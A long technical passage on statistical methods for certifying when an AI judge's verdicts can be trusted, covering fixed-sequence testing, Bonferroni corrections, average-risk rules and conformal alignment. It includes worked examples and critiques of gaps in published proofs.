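Letting a judge search the web adds a second cut-off, so there are many more combinations of cut-offs to search over. In the system built by Badshah and colleagues, the judge first decides from its own knowledge whether an answer to a factual question is right. The system accepts this verdict if its entropy is below a first cut-off. Otherwise, it runs a web search, adds the top three results to the prompt, and asks the judge again. It accepts the second verdict if its entropy is below a second cut-off, and otherwise the judge abstains.

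Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of four question sets, had two models answer them, and tested four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They used δ = 0.05 and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits, each with 1,000 questions for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Their rule for a judge with one cut-off requires every stricter cut-off to pass as well, which is a form of testing in a fixed order. For two cut-offs, they drop this requirement and try every pair of entropy values found in the calibration set. Among the pairs whose exact bound at the full δ is under the limit, they keep the one that accepts the most questions.

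With 1,000 calibration questions, there can be a million pairs. The proof covers any one pair fixed in advance. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that certifying the pair selected by the search requires a correction, which divides δ by the number of pairs. Because that number depends on the data, they note that dividing by n² is the strictly valid choice and makes little difference. With a million pairs, each pair's share of δ is 0.00000005. If there are no disagreements, the minimum number of accepted questions then rises from 29 to 160 for a 10% limit, and from 59 to 328 for a 5% limit.

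The next table gives results for Qwen3-8B judging answers that Qwen3-8B had written. The errors and coverages are averages over the 100 splits.

| Question set | Error limit | Test error, uncorrected | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10% | 8% | 63% | 1% |
| TriviaQA | 15% | 14% | 91% | 64% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 16% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 10% | 9% | 87% | 0% |
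| PopQA | 15% | 12% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 20% | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 15% | 13% | 49% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 20% | 18% | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 10% | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| NQ-Open | 15% | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| NQ-Open | 20% | 18% | 82% | 5% |

Badshah and colleagues' claim that the correction removes little coverage on TriviaQA and PopQA holds at a 20% error limit, which leaves the judge a wide margin. At a 10% limit, the correction removes almost all coverage on both datasets. They give no error figures for the corrected version and state only that the error stayed controlled.

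They use the uncorrected version for their main results because, they say, it controls the error well enough in practice. Their average over splits is limited evidence for this, because it doesn't show how many splits exceeded the limit. Under the guarantee, at most 5% of calibration sets should lead to a true error above the limit. The errors varied by one to two percentage points between splits. If the average is 18% and the limit 20%, a spread of one point would put about one split in 40 over the limit, and a spread of two points about one in six.

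There is also a small sign that luck affected which thresholds were chosen. On TriviaQA with a 15% limit, the uncorrected search accepted about 910 of the 1,000 calibration questions. The error rate among those can't have been much above 13%, or the thresholds would have failed the exact test. On the test questions, it averaged 14%. The thresholds therefore looked about one percentage point better on the labels used to choose them than on new ones.

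Even with the correction, the second cut-off usually earned its price. At a 20% limit, the judge with one cut-off and no web search covered 59% of TriviaQA, 3% of PopQA, 5% of HotpotQA and 7% of NQ-Open. The corrected search over pairs did better on the first three and slightly worse on NQ-Open. Web evidence explains only part of the gain. When Badshah and colleagues ran the second round with an empty space where the search results should be, the uncorrected version already covered 57% of HotpotQA, compared with 74% with real results. (Their text puts coverage without retrieval at 7% or less, which doesn't agree with their own table.)

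Badshah and colleagues believe the coverage that could be certified is much closer to the uncorrected figures, because neighbouring pairs of cut-offs accept almost the same questions, but they didn't measure this. A company could easily find out by fixing a coarser grid in advance. Ten values for each cut-off make 100 pairs, which lowers the minimum number of accepted questions needed to certify a 10% limit with no disagreements from 160 to 73.

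## Does testing thresholds in a fixed order avoid that cost?

It mostly does. In fixed-sequence testing, the company fixes the order of its tests before seeing any labels and stops at the first threshold that fails. It can then test each threshold at the full level δ, with no correction for how many there are. But because it stops at the first failure, it can miss looser thresholds that would have passed.

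Jung and colleagues calibrate their judges this way and credit the method to Bauer (1991), *Multiple testing in clinical trials*. A drug trial might, for example, test a high dose first, and a low dose only if the high dose works. For an AI judge, the usual order runs from the strictest threshold to the loosest. In the running example, with a 90% target at 95% confidence, the tests go like this:

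| Threshold λ | Disagreements among accepted pairs | p-value | Result at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 of 150 | 0.002 | passes |
| 0.80 | 18 of 300 | 0.010 | passes |
| 0.60 | 44 of 400 | 0.78 | fails, so testing stops |
| 0.50 | 84 of 500 | – | not tested |

The company certifies 0.80, the last threshold that passed. The limit for that threshold was 21 disagreements, the same as if the company had tested it alone. With a Bonferroni correction for a hundred thresholds, the limit was 13.

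### Why every test can use the full δ

The proof is short. Call a threshold bad if its true disagreement risk is above α.

1. Let λ* be the first bad threshold in the company's order. Nobody knows which one it is, but it depends only on the population and the order, and not on the labels. If the order contains no bad threshold, a false certificate is impossible.
2. To certify λ*, the company has to see it pass. To certify any bad threshold further along, the company has to get past λ* on the way, so λ* must pass in that case too.
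3. Every false certificate therefore requires λ* to pass.
4. Since λ* is one fixed threshold, the exact test passes it with probability at most δ.

In symbols,

$$P(\text{false certificate})\;\le\;P(\lambda^{*}\text{ passes})\;\le\;\delta .$$

The bad thresholds after λ* add nothing to the risk, because the company reaches them only if it has already made the error. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives the same argument, and *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) uses it to certify how much of a language model's working memory a system can discard.

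In the earlier example of a useless score, testing six thresholds and keeping any that passed gave a 23% chance of a false certificate. Testing them in a fixed order lowers that chance to just under 10%, because λ* is the first of the six.

Angelopoulos and colleagues place fixed-sequence testing inside a wider framework called Learn then Test. The user lists candidate values for an adjustable setting of a trained model. For each value, the user computes a p-value from the calibration data, under the null hypothesis that the true risk exceeds the limit. The user then certifies a set of values with any procedure that keeps the chance of even one false pass within δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every value in the set meets the limit, so the user can choose freely among them, even by looking at the calibration data again. Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing are both such procedures, and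 in the paper's experiments fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni.

The framework also works when a company has two requirements, such as 90% agreement overall and 85% on coding questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues test each requirement separately and use the larger of the two p-values. A bad threshold violates at least one requirement and can pass only if the test for that requirement wrongly passes, so δ doesn't need to be divided between them. *When to Forget* (2026), which certifies rules for deleting old material from an AI agent's context, limits each of two risks to 20% and divides an overall error level of 0.05 between them, testing each at 0.025. The guarantee doesn't require this division, which raises the minimum number of error-free calibration tasks from 14 to 17.

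### The step missing from Jung and colleagues' proof

Jung and colleagues prove that, at any fixed threshold, the upper confidence bound lies above the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. They then apply this result to the threshold that their procedure selects. That threshold depends on the labels, so it isn't fixed and the result doesn't cover it. Jin and colleagues repeat the proof with the same gap.

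The argument using λ* fills the gap in the proof. If the selected threshold misses the target, then λ* must have passed its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So the theorem is correct for a finite list of thresholds tested in a preset order, and the gap doesn't affect users of the method.

However, the last line of the published proof is slightly too strong. There, the bound at the selected threshold is above that threshold's true risk with probability at least 1 − δ, but fixed-sequence testing guarantees with that probability only that the true risk is at most α. Suppose a strict threshold has a true risk of 5% and almost always passes, while a much looser one has a true risk of 9.5% and usually fails. With δ = 0.05, the bound can be too low at whichever threshold the company selects, and the total chance of this can approach 10%.

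So the company can claim 90% agreement for λ = 0.80. If it had tested only that threshold, its 8.8% bound would have let it claim 91.2%. With a Bonferroni correction for four thresholds, all the bounds hold at once, so the company could use its 9.8% bound to claim 90.2%.

### Does the risk have to rise as the threshold falls?

Fixed-sequence testing doesn't require risk to rise as the threshold falls, and none of the four steps above assumes that it does. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that any order gives valid error control, but some orders have more power. The certificate in *When to Forget* likewise doesn't require risk to rise along the list of candidates, or each candidate to accept everything the previous one did. Jung and colleagues, however, write that they can use fixed-sequence testing because risk is "near-monotonic", meaning that it tends to rise as the threshold falls. Jin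 and colleagues go further and treat rising risk as an assumption on which the guarantee depends.

Rising risk matters for coverage. Take a judge with these true risks:

| Coverage | True disagreement risk |
|---|---|
| 20% | 4% |
| 40% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

This can happen if the judge is overconfident on one kind of question, so that many of its errors have fairly high scores. The company could safely accept every verdict, but if it tests thresholds from strict to loose, it will almost certainly have to stop at the one with 40% coverage and certify only 20%. The certificate is valid, but it covers 80 percentage points less than the company could have safely accepted. If the company had suspected the problem beforehand, it could have left out the middle threshold.

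The company has to choose which thresholds to test without using the calibration labels. If it sees the middle threshold fail and then drops it, λ* depends on the labels and the proof no longer works. It can still use the judge's scores on unlabelled pairs to place the thresholds, because those scores contain no information about agreement with people.

### What a better-ordered score gains

Jin and colleagues try to make the risk rise more steadily by training a new confidence score. They run the judge on each pair with many different sets of example labels, and a small neural network turns the resulting probabilities into one number. Training penalizes the network whenever a verdict that agrees with people doesn't score higher, by some margin, than one that disagrees. Training also adjusts the margin, because a wide one separates verdicts better but is harder to achieve on noisy data.

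The new score ranks verdicts better than Simulated Annotators does. For Qwen2.5-72B, the chance that a verdict matching the human label scores higher than one that doesn't rose from 0.61 to 0.71 on AlpacaEval and from 0.75 to 0.78 on Chatbot Arena. Jin and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the network will misrank new pairs, but agreement could still dip at particular thresholds.

They then repeated Jung and colleagues' experiment with new chains of three judges and an 85% target, again with 500 labels, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 random splits. In the next table, "success" is the share of splits that met the target. HH-RLHF is a collection of answers that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness.

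| First judge in the chain | Dataset | Coverage, Simulated Annotators | Coverage, trained score | Success, Simulated Annotators | Success, trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | AlpacaEval | 34.1% | 38.4% | 90.8% | 94.8% |
| Llama3-8B | HH-RLHF | 31.0% | 36.9% | 46.9% | 51.6% |
| Llama3-8B | Chatbot Arena | 51.8% | 56.4% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| Llama3-8B | TL;DR | 45.8% | 47.6% | 73.6% | 79.2% |
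| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 52.6% | 54.5% | 72.8% | 82.1% |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 42.5% | 47.2% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 84.8% | 85.2% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| Mistral-7B | TL;DR | 58.9% | 58.9% | 59.0% | 64.3% |

Coverage rose by 0 to 5.9 points, about 3 on average. The fairest comparisons are AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena with the first chain, where both scores met the target in at least 90% of splits and coverage rose by 4.3 and 4.6 points. The margin seems to matter, since the same network trained without it covered about as much as Simulated Annotators.

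Six of the eight success rates for the trained score are below 90%. Jin and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to scores that order verdicts badly, but a badly ordered score should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. Sampling error in the test items can explain some of the shortfall, but it can't explain why both chains met the target on HH-RLHF in 0% of splits when predictive probability was the score. The experiments probably depart from the procedure in the proof, for instance in how the program handles a judge with no passing threshold. Until someone finds the cause, the coverage gains are better evidence than the success rates.

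To achieve these gains, Jin and colleagues used about 3,000 additional training examples per dataset, six times the size of the calibration set, and training requires knowing whether the judge agreed with people on each one. The definition of the score, with five simulated people and five examples each, implies 155 runs of the judge per pair, compared with five for Simulated Annotators.

### Where should the sequence start?

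Jung and colleagues start at the largest threshold, for example 0.999, and work down. The calibration set may contain few pairs with scores that high. At 90/90, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted pairs to pass, so a sequence that begins with 10 fails its first test and certifies nothing. For each judge in their chain of three, the minimum is 33, or 6.6% of a 500-pair calibration set.

The paper doesn't mention a minimum accepted count. The chain reached 55.7% coverage on TL;DR, so the tests evidently didn't all stop at the first step. Either enough verdicts had scores near 1, or the program skipped thresholds that accepted too few pairs. Anyone implementing the published rule literally should check which explanation is right before paying for labels.

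The simplest remedy is to choose the starting threshold by how many calibration pairs it is expected to accept. If 13% of unlabelled pairs score at least 0.97, a calibration set of 500 will contain about 65 such pairs, give or take 15. The company can start at 0.97 and ignore stricter thresholds.

Starting at the bare minimum of 22 is a poor choice, because a single disagreement ends the procedure. Suppose the judge's true risk is 3% among its most confident verdicts:

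| Accepted pairs at the first threshold | Disagreements allowed at 90/90 | Chance of passing the first test |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 51% |
| 38 | 1 | 68% |
| 65 | 3 | 87% |
| 91 | 5 | 94% |

With 500 labels, starting at a threshold that accepts 65 or 91 pairs still means a coverage below 20%, where the risk should be low. With 100 labels, the same counts mean accepting most of the verdicts, and the true risk may be close to the limit or above it. A company with few labels therefore has to choose between a strict starting threshold, where one disagreement can make the first test fail, and a looser one, where the risk may be too high to pass.

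The 25-image minimum that Angelopoulos and colleagues set for their image classifier also keeps a single error from failing the first test. At their settings, 15 images without an error would pass, and 25 happens to be the smallest count that allows one error. They counted images in the calibration set, so the starting point depended on the calibration scores, a case the simple proof doesn't cover. This dependence is harmless if the risk rises steadily, because every group of items added after λ* then has an error rate above the limit. Setting the starting point from unlabelled items avoids this problem.

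### Why a fine grid loses coverage

Extra thresholds need no correction, but the company has to pass every one of them to reach the loosest.

Consider 100 labelled pairs sorted from most to least confident. The judge disagrees with people on only one pair, the 30th. The company wants a 90/90 certificate and tests after every pair, starting with the 22nd. The thresholds that accept 22 to 29 pairs pass, because they contain no disagreements. At 30 pairs there is one disagreement, and the p-value is

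$$0.9^{30}+30(0.1)(0.9^{29})\approx0.042+0.141=0.184 .$$

This is above 0.10, so testing stops and the company certifies 29% coverage.

Now suppose that the company had used unlabelled pairs to choose four thresholds, and that these accept 25, 50, 75 and 100 of the labelled pairs:

| Accepted pairs | Disagreements | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.034 |
| 75 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0003 |

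All four pass, and the company can accept every verdict. The labels are the same in both cases. With one disagreement, the test fails at 30 to 37 pairs and passes at 38 or more. The fine grid includes the eight thresholds that leave 30 to 37 pairs, which the coarse grid skips.

A fine grid that starts at 22 pairs requires 37 agreements in a row to get past this stretch. After that, it allows at most one disagreement among the first 51 pairs, two among the first 64, and so on. Each row of the next table gives the chance that the company passes all its tests and certifies 100% coverage with 100 labels, for a judge with a true risk of 3% at every threshold.

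| Accepted pairs at each threshold tested | Chance of certifying 100% coverage |
|---|---|
| 100 only | 92% |
| 65, 100 | 85% |
| 50, 100 | 55% |
| 25, 50, 75, 100 | 38% |
| Every count from 22 to 100 | 29% |

The placement of the early tests matters more than the number of tests. Adding a test at 65 pairs loses 7 points, but adding one at 50 loses 37, because that test allows at most one disagreement. With a real confidence score, there would usually be fewer disagreements near the top, so a fine grid would do somewhat better than it does here.

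Testing only at 100 pairs isn't always best, either. If that test fails, the company has no certificate, while a company that passed at 65 can fall back on 65% coverage. A coarse grid can also lose coverage by skipping good thresholds between one that passes and the next one tested, which fails. A reasonable compromise is to start at 60 pairs or more, leave wide gaps at first, and narrow them around the coverage where the risk is likely to approach the limit. By then there are enough pairs that one disagreement rarely determines whether a test passes.

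### Tied scores

Tied scores also reduce the number of thresholds that give different results. If 40 pairs all have a score of 0.98, any threshold accepts all of them or none. Ties are common when a judge states its confidence as a round number, or when its probabilities are so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to the same value.

Tied scores at the top can solve the starting problem, since the strictest threshold may already accept 60 pairs. Ties can also let the test skip thresholds that it would fail because of an unlucky disagreement. If the 26th to 40th pairs in the example above had the same score, the accepted count would jump from 25 to 40. One disagreement in 40 gives a p-value of 0.08, so that threshold would pass, as would all the looser ones.

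Tied scores can be a problem at lower thresholds. If a third of all pairs have the same score and accepting them all takes the risk above the limit, the company can't certify just some of them with a threshold on that score alone. It can split the group with a second score, or even at random, but only by a rule it sets without looking at the labels.

### Several starts, or an order learned from other labels

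When the company doesn't know where to start, it can choose several starting points in advance and divide δ equally among them. From each one, it tests looser and looser thresholds until one fails. By the same argument as before, the chance of a false certificate from each starting point is at most its share of δ, so the overall chance of a false certificate is at most δ.

In the 100-label example, suppose the company uses the fine grid with starts at 25 and 50 pairs, each tested at level 0.05. The first start fails immediately because 25 agreements give a p-value of 0.072, which is above 0.05. The second passes at 50 pairs and at every count after that, so the company certifies all 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest a coarse, evenly spaced set of perhaps 20 starts, but that is too many for a few hundred labels. At 90/90, the minimum number of pairs needed when there are no disagreements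 rises from 22 with one start to 29 with two, 36 with four and 51 with twenty.

Another variant, the fallback procedure, continues testing after a failure. Each threshold gets a share of δ in advance, and when a threshold passes, its share is added to the next one's. With four thresholds at 90/90, each starts with 0.025. In the example, the thresholds at 25 and 50 pairs fail, with p-values of 0.072 and 0.034. The one at 75 passes, so the one at 100 is tested at 0.05 and also passes. Every threshold gets at least its Bonferroni share, so the fallback procedure certifies everything that Bonferroni would on the same thresholds, and sometimes more.

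The company can also learn an order from a separate set of labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this for a system that finds objects in photographs, which has three thresholds that affect three kinds of error. They used part of their data to find a promising path through the combinations of thresholds, then used the rest to test the combinations along that path in a fixed order. The company could similarly use pilot labels for its AI judge to choose where to start and which thresholds to leave out because they look bad. Those labels can't count towards the certificate, but a mistake in the pilot affects only the test's power.

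*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) compares preset orders with Bonferroni when labels are scarce. The candidates are policies for deciding which of a language model's answers to accept. The two best orders ranked the policies by a "price". One order's prices were fitted on problems kept out of both calibration and testing, and the other's on a different benchmark. At the paper's main error target, these orders certified a policy in 23 and 22 of 300 calibration sets, while Bonferroni certified none. A good order therefore helped, but more than 90% of the sets still had too little evidence to certify any policy. At a target of 0.5% error, no order certified a policy in any set.

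A company also can't try several orders on the same labels and keep the one that gets furthest before a test fails. *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* limits its guarantee to a single sequence and requires a correction or new data to choose among several. The same applies if the company runs one sequence for each of two confidence scores. With δ = 0.10, it would have to run each at 0.05.

A preset path is especially useful when there are two cut-offs. If Badshah and colleagues had loosened both cut-offs of their web-search judge together along such a path, the minimum for a 10% limit would have stayed at 29 accepted questions instead of rising to 160. But they could not have chosen any pair of cut-offs outside that path, and one of those pairs might have had the most coverage.

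## Do guarantees that hold only on average need fewer labels?

Guarantees that hold only on average do need fewer labels. If a company only needs the disagreement risk to be at most 10% on average over possible calibration sets, a threshold can pass with 10 accepted pairs and no disagreements, while the exact test at 90% confidence needs 22. However, the theorem behind the rule that allows 10 pairs is false as stated, and the guarantees that do hold are weaker than they look.

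### A margin of one disagreement

Badshah and colleagues set the threshold in *SCOPE* with a rule that Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LEC*, short for linear expectation constraints. The rule gives every item a loss. An item on which the judge abstains has a loss of 0, an accepted agreement −α, and an accepted disagreement 1 − α. Averaged over the whole population, the loss at a threshold with coverage c and risk r is

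$$c\,r-\alpha\,c=c\,(r-\alpha),$$

which is zero or less exactly when the threshold meets its target. This avoids dividing errors by acceptances, a ratio that is unstable when few items are accepted.

On the calibration set, the losses add up to k − αm. The rule picks the loosest threshold at which this total is −1 or less:

$$k-\alpha m\le-1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad m\ge\frac{k+1}{\alpha}.$$

The 1 is a reserve for the next, unlabelled item, whose loss can't be more than 1 − α. For a 90% agreement target, the rule needs these accepted counts:

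| Disagreements k | Average rule | Exact test, 90% confidence | Exact test, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 | 20 | 38 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 52 | 61 |
| 3 | 40 | 65 | 76 |
| 4 | 50 | 78 | 89 |
| 5 | 60 | 91 | 103 |

The saving is larger for a judge that sometimes disagrees with humans but less often than the target allows. If the true risk at a fixed threshold is 6%, 50 accepted pairs pass the average rule 82% of the time. The exact test at 90% confidence needs 210 accepted pairs for an 80% chance of passing. At 60% coverage, the average rule needs about 83 labels and the exact test about 350.

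With thousands of labels, the gap between the two methods narrows, but the average rule still accepts more answers. Wang and colleagues compared them on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, using half for calibration and repeating the split 500 times. At a 5% error limit, the average rule accepted 49% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and the Clopper–Pearson bound accepted 39%. At a 10% limit, they accepted 89% and 83%, but at 15% both accepted everything.

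The *SCOPE* experiments are less informative about the saving. Badshah and colleagues report that *SCOPE* accepts up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a naive rule that requires only k/m ≤ α. But they used their own entropy score for *SCOPE* and predictive probability for the naive rule. The gain must come from this difference in scores, because any threshold that passes the *SCOPE* rule also passes the naive one, so the naive rule would accept at least as many verdicts on the same scores.

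### What the average leaves out

A guarantee that risk is at most 10% on average can hold even if half of all calibration sets lead to a risk of 5% and the other half lead to 15%, with equal coverage in both halves.

The average rule is very close to the naive one. With 300 accepted pairs, the naive rule allows 30 disagreements, the average rule allows 29, and the exact test at 95% confidence allows 21. The naive rule met the target in only about half of Jung and colleagues' splits, and allowing one fewer disagreement can't raise that share much.

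The *SCOPE* results fit this. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration items each, the average risk at a 10% limit was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four judges on all three benchmarks. An efficient rule that controls average risk should come this close to the limit. But with around 500 accepted calibration items, the observed risk has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. By a rough normal calculation, the true risk would be above 10% for more than 40% of calibration sets, and above 11.5% for about one in ten.

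A guarantee that holds on average may suit a company that draws new labels and recalibrates every week, because the good and bad weeks offset each other. If a company calibrates once and then judges a million pairs, it relies on a single draw of labels, and no later draws can offset a bad one.

### A judge that breaks the theorem

Both papers state the guarantee as a theorem. If the calibration items and the new item are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, then

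$$\frac{E[\text{new item accepted and wrong}]}{E[\text{new item accepted}]}\le\alpha,$$

where the averages run over the calibration set and the new item. This ratio is the probability that a verdict is wrong given that the system accepted it.

Consider a judge whose errors have nothing to do with its confidence and occur 11% of the time. Items are drawn independently, so they are exchangeable. Every threshold has a risk of 11%, and none should pass for a 90% target. But the ten most confident calibration items are all correct with probability

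$$0.89^{10}\approx0.31,$$

and the rule then has a threshold that passes. It has further chances at 20 items with one disagreement, 30 with two, and so on. With 500 labels, it accepts some verdicts for about 77% of calibration sets. Whichever threshold it picks, the accepted verdicts are wrong 11% of the time. The ratio in the theorem is therefore exactly 11%, above the promised 10%.

More labels don't help, because the ten most confident items are all correct 31% of the time whether the company has 500 labels or 500,000. The error rate can also exceed the permitted rate by much more than one point. If the same kind of judge errs 20% of the time, the rule accepts verdicts for only about one calibration set in six, but those verdicts are wrong at twice the permitted rate.

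The exact test would also sometimes certify a threshold for the 11% judge, but its guarantee allows for that.

### The step that fails

The error is in how the proof swaps the new item with the calibration items. Writing λ̂ for the threshold chosen from the n calibration items, Badshah and colleagues claim that

$$E\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]=E\Big[\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}L_i(\hat\lambda)\Big].$$

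This would hold if all n + 1 items had an equal part in choosing λ̂, but the rule uses only the n calibration items. It selects λ̂ because their losses there add up to −1 or less, a condition that the new item's loss doesn't have to meet. In the example, when the rule stops at ten agreements, each accepted calibration item has a loss of −0.10, while a new accepted item has an average loss of 0.11 − 0.10 = +0.01.

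Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives the correct identity. Each item takes a turn as the new one, and its loss is measured at the threshold chosen from the other n:

$$E\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]=E\Big[\frac1{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}L_i(\hat\lambda_{-i})\Big].$$

There are now n + 1 possibly different thresholds, and the calibration condition doesn't limit the sum of losses across them.

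The version of *LEC* in the 2026 proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference, keeps the faulty step and cites *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for it. The argument works in that paper because each item's loss never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. With the selective loss, a stricter threshold lowers the total by 1 − α for each disagreement it drops but raises it by α for each agreement it drops. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that its method can fail by an arbitrary amount if losses are allowed to rise.

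Badshah and colleagues mention that a threshold can pass when a stricter one fails, but they treat this as a reason to search for the loosest passing threshold, not as a problem for the proof.

### What would make the theorem true?

A larger reserve, such as −5 instead of −1, would not be enough. If a rule accepts verdicts after seeing some pattern of agreements and disagreements, the 11% judge can also produce that pattern, even if it rarely does, and the rule will then accept verdicts that are wrong 11% of the time. So any rule that ever accepts verdicts breaks the promise for some judge. Assuming that risk never falls as coverage rises doesn't help, because the 11% judge satisfies that assumption too.

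The theorem needs either an assumption that rules out such judges or a different guarantee. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, also note that the risk given acceptance is hard to control in finite samples without modelling assumptions.

One possible assumption is stability, which means that removing a single labelled item barely moves the threshold. Angelopoulos analyses the naive rule and lets K be the largest number of places in the confidence ranking that the threshold moves when one item is removed. The average loss is then at most

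$$\beta=\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}.$$

To turn this into a limit on the risk among accepted verdicts, the company has to divide β by the probability of acceptance, c, which gives α + β/c. The published corollary omits this division, so its limit is too low unless the judge accepts nearly everything. With 500 labels, 60% coverage and an average K of 5, the limit rises from 10% to about 13%.

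K tends to be small when confidence ranks verdicts well, and large when the error rate stays close to α over a wide range of thresholds. Angelopoulos estimated β by resampling the calibration data, and got 0.006 for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 labelled images. Without a correction, accuracy among accepted images was slightly below the 90% target. Lowering the permitted error by 0.006 brought it slightly above. *Learn then Test*, which gives a high-probability guarantee, was much more conservative. There is no proof yet that the resampled estimate is valid, so the corrected rule is a sensible approximation without a finite-sample guarantee.

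Another approach is to accept some excess risk and limit its size. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that when a rule chooses among N settings, the average loss exceeds its target by at most

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N)}{2n}}+\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2N)}}$$

for losses between 0 and 1. (Adding α to the selective loss puts it in that range.) For 100 settings, D is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 labels and 1.8 points with 10,000. They also show that for some populations this type of rule really does have an excess of that order, so a better proof can't remove it.

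For the company's four thresholds, plus the option of abstaining on everything, D is 5.8 points with 500 labels. At 60% coverage, dividing by c raises this to nearly 10 points, so a rule aimed at 10% risk could guarantee only about 20%. Aldirawi and colleagues restore the original target by aiming for α − D, but their proof then needs a fallback setting whose true loss is no more than α − D. Abstaining on everything doesn't qualify, because its loss on this scale is exactly α.

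*Conformal Risk Control* suggests restoring the one-way property by replacing each item's loss at a threshold with its largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. For a judge, this removes all credit for agreements, because an agreement has a loss of 0 once the threshold is strict enough to exclude it. The total then never falls below zero, so the judge abstains on everything.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, come closest to a published correction. They note that the usual finite-sample theorem doesn't apply to the loss in *LEC*, and claim only that their version controls the risk as the number of labels grows without limit. Their rule accepts a threshold only if every stricter candidate also passes, with a reserve of about 1 − α. With a 10% limit, no threshold can pass unless the strictest candidate accepts at least nine items.

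At a 15% error limit, Lin and Dong measured average errors of 14.3% on CoQA (conversational questions) and 13.8% on MedMCQA (medical questions). Their rule accepted more answers than one based on Hoeffding's bound, by about 6 percentage points on CoQA and 7 on MedMCQA. The exact bound would be a fairer comparison, since much of that gain could arise because Hoeffding's bound is loose for right/wrong labels.

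### Limiting errors as a share of all items

An average guarantee is much easier to prove if the company changes what it limits. Instead of the error rate among accepted verdicts, it can limit the share of all items on which the system accepts a wrong verdict. As *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* explains, this avoids the denominator that makes the selective risk hard to certify. A stricter threshold can only reduce the number of accepted errors, so the original theorem applies. For a limit of a on this share, the rule is

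$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le a.$$

With 500 labels and a limit of 6% of all pairs, the company can allow 29 disagreements. If the chosen threshold accepts 60% of pairs, this limit allows 10% of the accepted verdicts to be wrong, but if it accepts only 30%, the limit allows 20%. Bai and Jin recommend measuring errors as a share of all pairs for users with a fixed limit on total errors, and as a share of accepted pairs for users who want only low-risk cases accepted.

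### Conformal alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, provide an average guarantee of that second kind. Their method decides which outputs in a batch to trust, for example which machine-written radiology reports to pass to doctors. It limits the expected share of wrong selections,

$$E\left[\frac{\text{wrong selections}}{\max(\text{selections},1)}\right]\le\alpha,$$

known as the false discovery rate. A batch with no selections counts as zero.

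For each new pair, the company counts the calibration pairs that have at least as much confidence and on which the judge disagreed with people. If there are k of them, the new pair's p-value is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

The company then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the batch's m pairs by p-value, smallest first, and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m. It accepts the first k pairs, or none if no such k exists.

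In the running example, 18 disagreements have confidence of at least 0.80, so a new pair with confidence 0.80 has p = 19/501, or 0.038. If 60% of the batch scores at least 0.80, the limit is 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06, and all those pairs qualify. At confidence 0.60, p is 45/501, or 0.090, which exceeds the limit of 0.08, so the list of qualifying pairs ends somewhere between 0.80 and 0.60.

In terms of a threshold, the condition is k + 1 ≤ α(n + 1)c, where c is the coverage in the batch. Since nc is roughly m, this is almost the same as the rule in *SCOPE* and needs almost the same number of labels. The guarantees differ mainly in how they treat calibration sets for which the rule accepts nothing. For the 11% judge, *SCOPE*'s rule with 500 labels accepts nothing for about 23% of calibration sets. Counting those sets as zero error lowers the average error to about 8.5%, within the 10% limit. The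 theorem in *SCOPE* leaves them out of the average by dividing by the expected number of acceptances.

Counting empty batches as zero makes the guarantee provable, but a company that receives a non-empty list can't infer that the list's expected error rate is at most 10%. With the 11% judge, the expected error rate is 11% for every non-empty list, and the guarantee holds only because other calibration sets produce no list. Bai and Jin note that for large batches the false discovery rate comes close to the risk given acceptance, but that requires the judge to accept something nearly every time. This is likely for a judge with a useful score and a comfortable margin.

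The guarantee holds for any number of calibration items, provided they are exchangeable with the new ones. Calibration size affects how many pairs the method can select. No p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so even if the judge never disagrees with people, a list has to contain at least a share 1/(α(n + 1)) of the batch:

| Calibration labels n | Smallest possible selection, 10% limit | Smallest possible selection, 5% limit |
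|---|---|---|
| 20 | 47.6% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 19.6% | 39.2% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 19.8% |
| 500 | 2.0% | 4.0% |

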